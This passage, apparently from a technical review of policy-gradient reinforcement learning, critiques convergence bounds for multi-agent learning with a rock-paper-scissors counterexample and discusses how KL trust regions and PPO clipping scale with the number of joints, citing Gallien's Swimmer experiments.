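
This leaves an error that more training doesn't remove. Sahitaj and colleagues measure the most that any agent could gain by deviating, averaged over all rounds. Part of their bound on this gain falls as training continues, but the part due to the response stays constant. Their summary table omits the factor that keeps it constant, so readers could wrongly conclude that enough rounds can make the error as small as desired. With two agents, two actions each, ten states, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition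 sensitivity of 0.001, the constant part exceeds four million, although no return can exceed 10.

The result for natural policy gradients looks better because the whole bound falls to zero, provided that the probability of the best action stays above some fixed level. Sahitaj and colleagues also state that the policies eventually reach an exact stable equilibrium if the points where the updates stop are isolated from one another.

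That last claim has a counterexample with a single agent. Suppose the agent chooses rock, paper or scissors, and the reward for each action is its expected score against the agent's own current policy. The only stable policy is to play each action a third of the time. From any other policy that uses all three actions, every natural-gradient update increases the KL divergence from the stable policy to the agent's policy. For example, an update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and the divergence rises from 0.070 to 0.091. With a smaller step, the divergence still grows, but more slowly. The policy cycles through the three actions, each time coming closer to playing only one of them. The probability of the best action therefore repeatedly drops towards zero, so the condition for the better bound fails too.

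In experiments on two small games, a stronger response made the agents take longer to settle. In a game about keeping a safe distance, the policies could keep oscillating within a region when the environment replaced 15% of the agents' actions. Natural gradients usually settled faster than ordinary ones. As in the grid-world experiments, the main plots show whether learning settles but not whether the agents earn more reward.

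### Bodies with different numbers of joints

When a single agent controls many joints, its policy usually chooses each joint's torque independently, so the joints' KL divergences add up and their probability ratios multiply, as they do for a team of agents. *Beyond Fixed Morphologies* (Gallien, 2025) analyses how this affects a single policy that learns to control bodies of different sizes.

A fixed limit on total KL allows less change in each joint as the number of joints grows. With a limit of 0.01, the policy can shift each joint's mean torque by 0.1 standard deviations if the body has two joints, and by 0.045 if it has ten. Gallien finds that the length of TRPO's parameter step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of joints. With a fixed KL penalty, it is inversely proportional to the number of joints. Going from two joints to ten makes the step 2.2 times shorter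 under TRPO and five times shorter under the penalty. This assumes that the gradient does not depend on the number of joints.

PPO's clipping acts on the product of the joints' ratios, which spreads out as joints are added. Gallien compensates by multiplying ε by the square root of the number of joints. The table shows the effect when every joint's mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations and ε is 0.2:

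| Joints | Total KL | Ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 | Compensated interval | Ratios inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 85% | 0.72 to 1.28 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.37 to 1.63 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 34% | 0.11 to 1.89 | 95% |

Without compensation, clipping removes more of the data from larger bodies, so a policy that trains on mixed bodies learns less from them. Compensation reduces this difference by letting the whole policy move further. Sun and colleagues instead advise tightening each agent's limit in larger teams, to keep the total movement the same. The improvement theorem depends on the total movement, so it supports their approach. Gallien also warns that compensation undermines the trust region in very large action spaces. At ε = 0.2 and 25 joints, the lower end of the clipping interval reaches zero, so clipping no longer limits how much less likely a bad action can become.

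Gallien tested the method on Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that propels itself through a fluid, with two to ten joints chosen at random during training. The policy used a *graph neural network*, which treats the body as a set of connected joints, so it works for any number of joints. Compensated PPO reached its final level about 200,000 steps sooner than standard PPO, but the final rewards were similar. Gallien tuned ε only for the compensated version and used the same value, 0.111, for both. Compensation raised ε to between 0.16 and 0.35, so the faster learning may have come from looser clipping in general. A standard version with ε fixed at about 0.27 would have tested this.

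Both versions also controlled a 20-joint body they had never trained on, and they received more reward with it than with any of the smaller bodies. Gallien suggests that a longer body moves more like a smooth wave, so each joint has less to do.

A graph network also removes one obstacle to using a trust region when an agent gains new parts. The old network already assigns probabilities to the actions of an added joint, so the KL divergence between the old and new policies is defined. The designer still has to choose whether to limit the divergence for each part or in total. If an agent went from two parts to 200 and each kept a KL limit of 0.01, the total allowed per update would rise from 0.02 to 2. In Gallien's experiment, the number of joints was random and did not depend on the policy, so the results do not cover agents that acquire new parts through their own actions.
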